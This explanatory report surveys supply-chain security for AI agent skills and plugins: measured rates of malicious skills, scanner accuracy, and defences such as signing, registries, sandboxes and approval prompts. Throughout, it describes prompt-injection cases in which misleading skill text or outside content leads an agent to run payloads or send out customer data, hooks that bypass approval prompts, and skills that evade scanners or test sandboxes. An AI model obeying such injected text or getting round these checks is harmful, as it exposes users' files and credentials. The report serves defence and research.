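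Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, including many that the marketplace had already removed. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from this set, which left 193 skills, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. A count of malicious listings therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few attackers uploaded, and one campaign can multiply the count within days.

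Researchers also have to decide how to classify skills that are openly aggressive. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that many skills flagged on live marketplaces openly used words like "stealer". Some were security testing tools, which are designed to attack systems but don't target their user. The study groups these openly aggressive skills separately from the 82 that hid a malicious payload behind an ordinary function.

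### Counts of vulnerable skills

Yang and colleagues report that an earlier study, by some of the same researchers as the January collection, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Liu and colleagues describe these as potentially risky patterns and note that the method couldn't separate malice from carelessness or confirm that the suspicious code would ever run. The 26.1% is therefore closer to the share of skills worth a second look, though it is often quoted as the share that are dangerous.

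The 10.7% figure for Cisco's Skill Scanner, an open-source tool, is even less clear. Liu and colleagues describe it in one place as the share of skills the scanner rated critical and in another as its false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged. If the figure covers their whole collection, these two shares would be nearly equal, because so few of the skills were confirmed as malicious.

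Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, tested how much such warnings mean. They checked all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for honest mistakes only. Two of these mistakes also occur in other software. A skill can depend on an outdated library with a publicly known flaw, or its own code can pass outside input to a command without checking it.

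Outdated libraries were common. Of the 3,128 skills whose library versions the researchers could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on a version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of those, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 88.7% of the warnings still applied, although more than half of the skills had been updated by then.

However, few of these flaws could be attacked through the agent. Such an attack works only if the vulnerable function receives input from the agent, which was true in only 47 of the 1,555 skills. Most of the affected libraries were never imported when the skill ran, or the skill didn't use the faulty part.

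Mistakes in a skill's own code were rarer but more serious. The scanner flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed that 315 were exploitable. In a sandbox, the researchers could exploit 21 of the 22 flagged cases of this kind that they tried, but none of the 14 library flaws. A third kind of mistake was printing secrets where the model can read them. Counting these, 381 skills, or 0.8% of ClawHub, had at least one confirmed problem.

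Li and colleagues then gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that contained an attack. The agent ran the attacker's payload with 97 of them. In 95 of those cases, the agent's own shell ran the payload before the skill had started. The reviewers had judged the code of 56 of the 97 skills safe. To separate attacks caused by the shell from those caused by the skill's code, the researchers repeated the successful attacks with a tool that started programs without a shell. Only 10 still worked, all through confirmed flaws in the skills.

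The rate for skill code was 5% of the sample. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, so fewer of these attacks might work on a current agent. But the experiment shows that a flagged skill and a successful attack can occur together without one causing the other.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | Marketplace and date | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
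| Koi Security | ClawHub, February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills, during a large campaign | 341 (12%) |
| Snyk, as cited by Guo and colleagues | ClawHub, early 2026 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Skills matching a suspicious pattern | 4,287 (4.4%) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same collection | 98,380 | Malicious after trial runs and manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
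| Yang and colleagues | The same collection | 98,380 | Of those 157, malicious on a second review | 95 (0.10%) |
| Earlier study, as cited by Yang and colleagues | Public catalogues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability, without confirmation | 26.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, as cited by Liu and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Rated critical, or wrongly flagged | 10.7% |
| Li and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | 48,682 | A library with a known flaw | 1,555 (3.2%) |
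| Li and colleagues | The same collection | 48,682 | A confirmed, unintended security problem | 381 (0.8%) |

The share of skills flagged also depends heavily on the scanner. *Context Matters* (2026) compared the warnings on ClawHub and found that OpenClaw's scanner flagged up to 41.93% of skills, VirusTotal (Google's service that checks files with many antivirus engines) 36.20%, and Cisco's scanner 16.74%. On another marketplace, Skills.sh, at least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of those had a warning from only one.

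Yang and colleagues later collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes, in which NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,560 skills it examined. It is very unlikely that almost half of a marketplace is dangerous, so most of these warnings probably concern harmless skills.

All these figures count each listing equally, however many people installed it, so they are poor estimates of a user's risk. Someone who installs ten popular skills is not choosing at random from a catalogue full of abandoned projects and near-copies. But popular skills aren't necessarily safe. The 381 skills with confirmed mistakes had 529,181 downloads between them, and among skills containing code, they were downloaded more than the unflagged ones. Automated copying inflates download counts, though the researchers found a similar pattern in installation counts. These studies give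 no comparable figure for how many people ran a malicious skill.

### What the figures say about whole plugins

These studies counted skills, so their rates can't be applied directly to whole plugins. A plugin with more parts has more places for harmful code, but a marketplace that reviews plugins before listing them may have fewer harmful ones. Liu and colleagues excluded MCP servers and officially curated collections from their sample.

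The results include a few cases that resemble harmful plugins. One skill came with an MCP configuration and built-in credentials that connected anyone who installed it to the attacker's workspace. Another used Claude Code's hooks to watch every tool call and send the results to an outside server. These cases show that attackers use the other parts of a package, but there are too few to estimate how common harmful plugins are.

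The earlier cases of fake editor extensions and hijacked skills have the same limitation. They include only the harmful items that someone found, and the total number of items is unknown, so we can't calculate what share is harmful.

### What code analysis finds

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Most finish in a few seconds. More advanced scanners trace how data moves through the code, for example from a key file to a network request.

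Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which marketplaces already use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Some of the scanners can also use a language model, and the choice of model affected the results. The table gives a selection:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
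| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

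Rules fail most often when the attack is written in ordinary language. On one dataset of such attacks, the rules in Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Adding a language model raised these rates to 96.8% and 64.5%. Rules also miss malicious code that nobody wrote a rule for. Cisco's rules missed a weather skill that added the attacker's key to the computer's list of permitted logins, though SkillSpector's caught it.

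The same lack of context causes scanners' false alarms. A phone-call skill logs in the normal way, by sending its API key to the service that issued it, but a scanner that looks only for keys leaving the computer can't tell this from theft. Other false alarms came from words such as "system" or "policy" in harmless sentences. The largest single cause was access to credentials or local data, which accounted for 36% of the false alarms Yang and colleagues analysed.

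Antivirus services have a different weakness, in that they can miss malicious skills that don't contain known malware. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. It caught 21.6% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged only four harmless ones. On the 703 skills collected from ClawHub, it caught 87.9%. Most of those used a fake prerequisite to deliver known malware, which antivirus engines recognise well. A test on past attacks alone would have ranked VirusTotal near the top. Its false-alarm rate may be higher in practice, since Guo and colleagues chose harmless skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening.

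### What a language model adds

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and compare them with its stated purpose, so it can notice that a spreadsheet tool has no reason to upload the spreadsheet. This explains the large gains in the table. The best result in the test by Yang and colleagues came from skill-vetter, a community-made skill that guides a coding agent through a review. With Qwen3.6, an open model the researchers ran on their own machines, skill-vetter missed 62 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 37 harmless ones.

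In 64% to 90% of the attacks they missed, depending on the scanner, language-model scanners identified the malicious content but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it during review. In 92 cases, skill-vetter let a skill pass because the folder contained no executable code for the harmful instruction. The main method in the ClawHub campaigns was an instruction of this kind, to download and run an outside program.

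A scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each language-model scanner three times on the same skills with Qwen3.6. On the 129 difficult skills from the January collection, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57.4% and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. The overall scores barely moved because changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. An author whose skill fails could therefore resubmit it unchanged, and it might pass.

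The researchers reduced false alarms by revising the model's instructions. Among other changes, they told skill-vetter to check whether a sensitive operation served the skill's purpose. On 150 new harmless skills, its average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from 66 to 9. But on a benchmark the team hadn't used before, the original version with Qwen3.6, which had done best in the main test, missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the revised version missed slightly more.

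Results vary just as widely between research groups. In that main test, the rules in Cisco's scanner caught 36.1% of malicious skills, and Guo and colleagues measured 35.6%. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. That study flagged skills by their number of alerts, using a threshold set on a separate sample. Adding a small language model raised false alarms to 40 of 60. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 mini flagged 1,465 of 4,000 harmless skills (37%), about twice the rate that Yang and colleagues measured with any of their three models.

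A developer's own test can make a scanner look better than it would be in use. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents SkillFortify, a scanner that caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. But the harmless skills were generated for the test. The paper notes that real ones would be harder to classify because they routinely run programs and contact the network, and it gives this as the main reason to doubt that the result would hold outside the test.

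### What a trial run adds

A trial run executes the skill in a sealed environment and records what happens. It can catch disguised code, because the code's real behavior shows when it runs, and it can show whether a suspicious line ever runs. Some harm appears only when the agent acts on the skill's text, so inspecting the files can't rule it out.

But a suspicious action doesn't prove malice. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, 762 skills triggered an indicator, and the reviewers left 605 of them (79%) unconfirmed. The combined method had a reported precision (the share of skills it called malicious that were malicious) of 99.6%, measured on 300 skills. Half came from the 157 that the method itself had confirmed, and half from skills that had matched no pattern. This sample leaves out the ambiguous skills that cause most errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how the method would do on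 a new collection.

A test run can also miss an attack that starts only on a certain date, on a particular computer or in a second session, or one that detects the test environment and does nothing. Liu and colleagues found skills that stayed inactive until a code word arrived through a hook.

Guo and colleagues tested whether running malicious skills in a sandbox would reveal the harm they were designed to do. This was close to the best case for detection because they had generated the skills and knew what harm to look for, which a marketplace would not. They made up to three attempts to repair each skill that failed. They found evidence of the intended harm in 94.5% of attacks through code, but in only 75.8% of attacks through instructions and 62.5% of those with hidden instructions. Some of the failures were probably attacks that didn't work, rather than harm that went undetected.

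### What a warning is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when few skills are malicious. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

- Malicious skills: 100, of which the scanner flags 90.
- Harmless skills: 9,900, of which the scanner flags 495.
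- Total flags: 585, of which 90 are right, or about 15%.

About five in six flagged skills are not malicious. A pass is more informative, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged skills are malicious, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

The scanner in this example has a slightly lower false-alarm rate than any language-model scanner tested by Yang and colleagues. At the rates measured for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, 13% of flags would be correct. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, as in the January collection, the same scanner would flag about 15 malicious skills and 629 harmless ones, so 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

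Requiring two scanners to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if their errors were unrelated. In the illustrative marketplace, both would flag 81 malicious skills and about 25 harmless ones, so 77% of the joint flags would be right. But Yang and colleagues found that different scanners often raise false alarms for similar reasons. Requiring agreement would also let through any malicious skill that either scanner misses.

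A person has to examine the remaining flags, and marketplaces may struggle to afford that. The two researchers who checked 3,428 warnings about ClawHub skills for Li and colleagues did the equivalent of about two months' work for one person. At that pace, one person would need almost two years to check SkillSpector's nearly 39,000 "do not install" warnings on ClawHub.

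## What limits the damage a plugin can do?

People can stop a harmful plugin, or limit what it does, at several points. Publishers can protect the release, companies can block its installation, and the runtime can check what it loads and restrict what runs. Afterwards, a log can show what happened. Each defence works better against some kinds of harm than others.

### Protecting the release

To exploit a legitimate plugin, an attacker usually has to get bad code into the branch or release that users install from. Red Hat therefore advises maintainers to block direct writes to that branch, require a second person to approve every change, and give administrators no way to bypass these rules. It advises requiring two approvals for changes to the scripts that build and publish the plugin, because an edited script can steal passwords or publish a release by itself. Under these rules, an attacker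 who steals one maintainer's account still can't get bad code to users.

Publishing also needs protection, because anyone who copies a publishing token, like the ones Wiz found in public repositories, can publish with it. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, offer an alternative called trusted publishing. The registry accepts releases from one named repository and build process, which identifies itself with a credential that soon expires, so the maintainer has no long-lived token to leak.

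Signing lets users check where a package came from. Sigstore, an open-source project, signs packages with short-lived certificates tied to an identity and records every signature in a public log. If Cursor had required Anthropic's signature on the Claude Code extension, the tampered copy would probably have failed the check. But a signature doesn't show that the code is safe, since a malicious author can sign a plugin too.

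These controls do little about misleading text. Red Hat recommends automatic checks for leaked keys and unsafe code, but notes that such tools have nothing to analyse in a SKILL.md file. It advises having a person review every change to a skill as if it were code. The reviewer should look for instructions that go beyond the skill's purpose, send data elsewhere, claim priority over the user, or appear in a setup section or example, where reviewers pay less attention.

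The main drawback of a second review is the time it takes, and a project with one maintainer has no second reviewer. Users can often see from the public repository whether a project uses second reviews. Red Hat estimates that this check takes about five minutes but admits that a determined attacker could pass it.

Where no marketplace pins the plugin to a commit, Red Hat suggests installing from a tagged release instead of the repository's latest code.

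### Deciding what may be installed

OpenClaw's list of permitted plugins, `plugins.allow`, keeps out plugins the owner didn't choose, with some exceptions. According to OpenClaw, the plugin selected for the agent's memory and any built-in chat channels the owner has enabled load even if the list omits them. The list of forbidden plugins has no such exceptions, so an owner who wants to be sure a plugin stays off should put it there.

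The list doesn't help an owner judge a plugin she is about to install, but she can use the setting `security.installPolicy` to run her own command on the downloaded files. If the command returns "warn", she has to type the plugin's name to continue. If it returns "block" or fails, the installation stops. The policy also covers updates and skills.

If a security check fails, the installation should stop. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41377* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 that let owners install an unscanned plugin after a failed security scan, with only a warning.

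OpenClaw also reserves some functions for its own and other official plugins. A third-party plugin from npm can't start an agent turn from a hook or raise its own authority in the Gateway, even if the owner reinstalls it. This limit is part of OpenClaw's plugin interface, so it probably wouldn't restrain a hostile module.

#### Administrators' controls in Claude Code and Codex

Companies can make these decisions for their staff. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy that an administrator deploys to every developer's machine and that developers generally can't loosen. The policy can limit which marketplaces developers may add (`strictKnownMarketplaces`), block particular ones, and restrict MCP servers to an approved list.

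According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, another setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, makes Claude Code block the hooks in users' own settings, in projects and in most plugins. Claude Code still runs the company's hooks, those of plugins the company has force-enabled, and those supplied through the Agent SDK. The deployment assistant's release checks would therefore stop working until an administrator enabled the plugin for everyone. Codex has its own policy file, `requirements.toml`.

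Administrators can easily miss that a restriction they set isn't in force. Suppose a company lists its approved marketplaces in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console. By default, Claude Code applies only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, and the console ranks above the file. Claude Code therefore ignores the marketplace list without a warning, although its status command names the source it skipped.

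An administrator can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead. Merging also adds permissions and hooks from lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic recommends it only if administrators control every source.

Similarly, if an administrator turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to restrict MCP servers but no source contains an approved list, Claude Code loads every server that isn't explicitly forbidden. Sessions on Anthropic's machines don't read a policy file stored on the developer's laptop, so the console has to deliver the policy for them.

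### Checking that the reviewed version is the one that runs

To avoid a flaw like Plugin4Shell, the runtime has to calculate the hash of the downloaded code itself. Some programs don't, including mcpd, Mozilla.ai's tool for managing a company's MCP servers and passing agents' requests to them. mcpd has its own plugins, which can check or log each request on the way. According to *mcpd Plugins*, an administrator can write the expected commit hash in the configuration. When mcpd starts, it requests each plugin's hash and rejects any plugin that returns a different one. This catches accidental mix-ups between versions, but a malicious plugin can report the expected hash, and its code is already running by the time mcpd checks.

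#### A registry that the loader checks

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, built a system called Sigil that ties the review of a skill to the moment an agent loads it:

1. The author submits a skill with a manifest of the tools and data it needs. The registry gives it an identifier calculated from its content, its author, the previous version and the time.
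2. At least five auditors examine the skill by any method they like and vote. An auditor with a better record has more weight, and the skill needs 60% of the weighted vote.
3. The registry stores the approved skill, or only its hash, with the manifest and the audit report. Nobody can alter a record without detection.
4. When the agent wants the skill, a separate loader fetches the approved copy. If the skill is stored on the user's computer, the loader calculates its hash and compares it with the record.
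5. The loader compares the manifest with what the user allows, and asks her or stops if the skill wants more.

The model can choose a skill but can't skip the loader, so a misled model can't turn off the checks. The design depends on agent makers accepting this loader as the only way to load skills.

To test it, the researchers made 250 altered copies of 50 clean skills. The loader rejected all 250, as expected from a hash comparison. They then submitted the altered copies as new versions, as an attacker who controlled the author's account might. The audit rejected 95.1%, so about 12 would have entered the registry with valid records.

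They also tested the audit on 1,079 real skills, of which they had labelled 779 malicious and 300 harmless:

| Audit | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScan, the best single method | 5.7% | 0% |
| Six methods voting together | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| The same vote without Security Scanner | 2.1% | 3.6% |

Voting caught roughly 33 more malicious skills than SkillScan did, but it also rejected about 14 harmless ones. These numbers probably overstate the audit's performance, because scanners helped pick the candidates for labelling and some of the same scanners then took part in the test. The vote was also fixed and equally weighted, so the experiment doesn't measure how a real committee of auditors would do.

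Checking a skill at loading took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on where the registry was stored, and fetching the record took nearly all of that time. Auditing a skill took about 675,000 tokens across the four methods whose language model use the researchers could measure. That is 4.5% of the monthly allowance they assumed for a $20 subscription. At that rate, auditing every skill once in a catalogue the size of ClawHub's, about 84,560 skills, would use about $76,000 worth of subscriptions. Security Scanner used 62% of the tokens and improved the result very little, so it would be sensible to leave it out.

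Sigil also limits what skills can do together. When the agent loads several for one request, by default it can use only the permissions that all of them declare, and the user has to approve the rest. If the customer records, bug reports and mail plugins from the earlier example were written as skills, they would have almost no permissions in common. The user would have to approve both the lookup and the email, which would give her a chance to stop the theft but would also interrupt legitimate work.

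Shen and colleagues report that this stopped 90.2% of attacks in a test with 33 malicious skills. They also mention one missed case, which would make the rate 97%, so the 90.2% figure needs an explanation. They don't claim protection against skills that influence each other through text in the shared context.

Sigil pays its auditors and fines those who vote against the majority. In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors nearly doubled their credits, and auditors who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost everything. The simulation assumed that most auditors were honest. The fine could discourage an auditor who is the only one to notice a subtle attack. She loses money at once and is compensated only if a later audit proves her right, and the researchers admit that the compensation may not cover her loss.

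Like a pin, Sigil's check doesn't cover the code behind a remote server.

### Separate processes and sandboxes

mcpd runs each of its plugins as a separate program, in a fixed order. Plugins that check who is calling run before those that check permissions, and only plugins in the "content" category may change a message. A plugin that crashes doesn't bring down mcpd. An administrator can mark a plugin as required, so that a request fails if the plugin does.

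This arrangement is better than OpenClaw's at keeping the service running, but in its description Mozilla.ai doesn't promise to limit which files a plugin can open. A logging plugin in mcpd also receives the requests and responses it logs, including any customer data in them.

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. According to OpenClaw, its standard Docker sandbox has no network access, has a read-only system disk and runs as a user without special privileges. Tools inside it can't access the agent's working folder unless the owner shares it, and OpenClaw blocks sharing of folders that usually hold credentials. While the sandbox is active, the model has no option to run an individual command outside it.

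The sandbox doesn't cover native plugins, but the owner can limit the damage they do by running the ones she trusts less on a second Gateway with its own credentials. OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally each under a different user account or on a different computer.

Whether a plugin can work in a sandbox without network access depends on its task. The time-zone converter works normally there, but the deployment assistant can't reach its platform. The owner has to give it network access, and how well the sandbox protects her then depends on which addresses she permits.

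Agent products differ in how they isolate an agent's work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Codex-style agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a copy of the files and limited network access. Claude Code can isolate files and network access on the user's computer, but Li and colleagues note that users have to turn this on and that it didn't exist when Anthropic introduced skills.

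According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, ChatGPT shows a plugin's displays in an isolated frame that can't read the clipboard and can contact only listed addresses. If a display embeds a page from the plugin's own site, that page follows its own rules. OpenAI doesn't restrict the network access of the plugin's server.

#### Isolation for text

Sandboxes contain code well, but they don't stop misleading text from acting inside the model's context. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills, the only "sandbox" for a skill made of text is the model's tendency to follow the right instructions, and prompt injection bypasses it.

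Researchers have tried dividing the agent's context between apps. *IsolateGPT* (2024) isolates each outside app and lets apps interact only through a controlled interface. Its developers report no loss of functionality, and the isolation added less than 30% performance overhead for 75.73% of test queries.

*ACE* (2025) found three ways around this separation. In IsolateGPT, one model plans the task from the apps' descriptions, and another reads their output to decide which app to call next. A malicious description can distort the plan, and malicious output can disrupt the task or control which app is called next. Isolating the apps from each other does little to stop these attacks, because a model still reads text from all of them.

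Agents in use have even less separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied, all of which kept tool results in one shared context. It proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory.

A stricter design, CaMeL, takes decisions about data away from the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules to it. In the bug-report example, the software would record that the email address came from a stranger, and a rule could forbid sending customer records there. This protection doesn't depend on the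 model noticing the attack. The Forum adds that fixed controls alone may reduce usefulness too much, and suggests combining them with classifiers that look for attacks.

Some designs limit the damage by undoing it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews one that groups an agent's actions into units it can reverse. Its developers reported that it intercepted every high-risk command and that every rollback succeeded, but they ran the test themselves. A rollback can restore deleted files, but it can't take back data a plugin has already sent to someone else.

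### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential limits what an attacker gains if the other defences fail. The deployment assistant's token should let it read a release's health and roll the release back, but not delete versions or add users. OpenAI tells plugin authors to request only the access they need and to check that access on every tool call.

The credential can also be short-lived, so code that steals it has little time to use it. OpenClaw can run coding work on a temporary cloud machine that holds no permanent keys for models, GitHub or cloud services. The machine gets a credential that lasts ten minutes, and its requests to the model go through the Gateway.

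Narrow credentials do little to limit the damage a native plugin can do, because it can read every other token in the Gateway. Even with narrow credentials, someone who misleads the agent can misuse the agent's legitimate access, for example by getting it to roll back a working release.

Two research designs apply the same idea to each task. *SkillScope* (2026) aims to permit an action only if the user's request allows it and the task requires it. If the engineer asks for a health check and the skill also uploads a usage report, SkillScope should block the upload. *SkillGuard* (2026) lets the user approve a sensitive action once, approve it for the session, or refuse it. Both are attractive because a skill can be harmless for one request and excessive for another. But SkillScope has to infer what a task needs from the user's ordinary-language request, so it will sometimes block a necessary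 step or allow an unnecessary one.

The Forum also discusses a rule from Meta that no agent should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta at once. A softer version lets an email agent read mail only from trusted senders, or send it only to approved recipients. The second option suits the bug-report example because the stranger's address wouldn't be approved.

Agents that handle text from strangers should also have fewer tools. OpenClaw recommends denying them the tools that read the Gateway's configuration, schedule jobs, and start or message other sessions.

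### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can let the user stop a misled model before it acts, but native plugins and hooks can act without asking for approval. Red Hat cites a PromptArmor demonstration in which a malicious hook let an action bypass Claude Code's approval prompt. Attackers could then steal the user's files through prompt injection.

Many agents run without approval prompts, as OpenClaw does by default. In the tests for *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), Pi, Agent Zero and Pochi ran without an approval step, and the researchers set others, including Hermes Agent and Cline, to approve everything automatically. Of the agents tested, only DB-GPT ran in a sandbox. These were test settings, but people who run agents unattended have reasons to choose similar ones.

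*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw with and without an approval layer in 47 attack scenarios. Without the layer, OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. With the layer, the best result was 91.5%, or 43 of the 47. However, no configuration stopped even a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox.

The experiment didn't include real users deciding on prompts, so 91.5% is closer to what prompts could achieve with an attentive user. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through prompts without reading them, which produces only the appearance of oversight. Prompting less often, and only for actions that are hard to reverse, would probably get each prompt more attention, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

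### Logs

A log can show which machines ran a bad version of a plugin and which credentials to replace, though it doesn't prevent the damage. mcpd can log every call that passes through it, and the agents and servers don't need to be changed. It can't log what a plugin does on its own, such as opening a file.

Companies may also have a less complete record of an agent's actions than they expect. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* warns that Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't capture every tool call, file access or command in Claude Code. The consultancy advises combining the API's data with Claude Code's telemetry and with device and network logs. Logs stored off the user's computer are also safer, because a plugin running under her account may be able to edit the ones on it.

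OpenClaw has a command that compares an agent's settings with a company's written policy. According to OpenClaw's *Policy*, the command reports differences but doesn't block tool calls, so someone has to read the reports and act on them.

Detailed logs can expose private information. OpenAI advises authors to remove personal details and avoid storing the raw text of prompts unless they need it. But an investigator may need that text to find out which sentence misled the model.

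### The defences against three kinds of harm

| Defence | Harmful code | Misleading text | Tampered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher controls | Make it harder for an outsider to add code; don't restrain a malicious author | Help only if a person reads the text | Good against stolen accounts and tokens; weak if the marketplace itself is breached |
| Allowlists and install policies | Keep out unapproved plugins | Keep out unapproved skills, but not text fetched later | Limit the sources, but an approved source can serve a bad copy |
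| Checking the content at loading | Confirms the version, not its safety | The same, and only for text in the package | Strong if the runtime calculates the hash; doesn't cover remote servers |
| Separate process | Protects the runtime from crashes, but not the user's files | No effect | No effect |
| Sandbox | Strong for code inside it; none for native plugins outside it | Limits what a misled agent can do | Limits what a tampered copy can reach, if it runs inside |
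| Narrow credentials | Reduce the value of a stolen token | Limit what a misled agent can change | Reduce the value of a stolen token |
| Approval prompts | Miss hooks and native code | Can stop a visible harmful action | No effect |
| Logs | Help afterwards, if the code can't alter them | Show the action, though not always its cause | Help to find who ran the bad version |

For a company that installs plugins from strangers, I would prioritize a sandbox and narrow credentials over another scanner, because they still help when a reviewer makes a mistake.

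### Who should be responsible?

OpenClaw and Anthropic place much of the responsibility on the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. OpenClaw treats an installed plugin as trusted code, and Anthropic rejected the Hookify report because the user had accepted the folder. The best argument for this is that only the operator knows what data the agent can reach and which risks are worth taking. A company with secret designs and a student with a hobby project shouldn't have to follow the same restrictions. But operators can choose well only if they can see what they are agreeing to.

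Red Hat directs most of its advice to publishers, who know what the plugin is supposed to do and control the repository it comes from, so they can stop an attack before it reaches anyone. Users depend on publishers to do this work, but it doesn't protect them from a publisher who means harm.

A marketplace can see patterns that no single user could notice, such as a few accounts publishing most of the malicious skills, and it can remove an account's listings for everyone at once. But its scanners raise many false alarms, and it has to pay people to check them. Under Sigil, paid auditors share the reviewing, but someone still has to fund their work.

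The case for holding the agent's maker responsible is that the maker writes the software that enforces every limit. Only the agent could have checked the downloaded commit in Plugin4Shell, and one corrected version protected everyone who updated. The maker also chooses the defaults, which many users never change. Makers can fairly reply that stricter defaults would break useful plugins, and that they can't know what access each company wants to give plugins.

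The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of these makers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and wants guidance to match what each party controls. This reasonable principle doesn't settle a case like LayerX's calendar attack, where each party could say it had done its share. A better test is who could most easily have prevented the harm. By that test, the publisher is responsible for a leaked token, and the maker is mostly responsible for an unchecked hash or a sandbox that is off by default. Operators would still be responsible for giving an agent more access than its work needs.

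### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency published security design considerations for MCP in May 2026. The Forum cites them to support its point that MCP's access controls are only as good as each developer's implementation, and that the protocol alone guarantees little.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025. The day before, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an article arguing that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. The Forum cites the article in its account of prompt injection.

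On 9 March 2026, Anthropic responded to a request for views on the security of AI agents from NIST, the US standards agency. The Forum cites that response for the practice of offering a directory of vetted tools while letting users and companies add their own. It considers NIST's existing frameworks still useful for protecting infrastructure, though the agency's main cybersecurity framework dates from 2014 and wasn't written with agents in mind.
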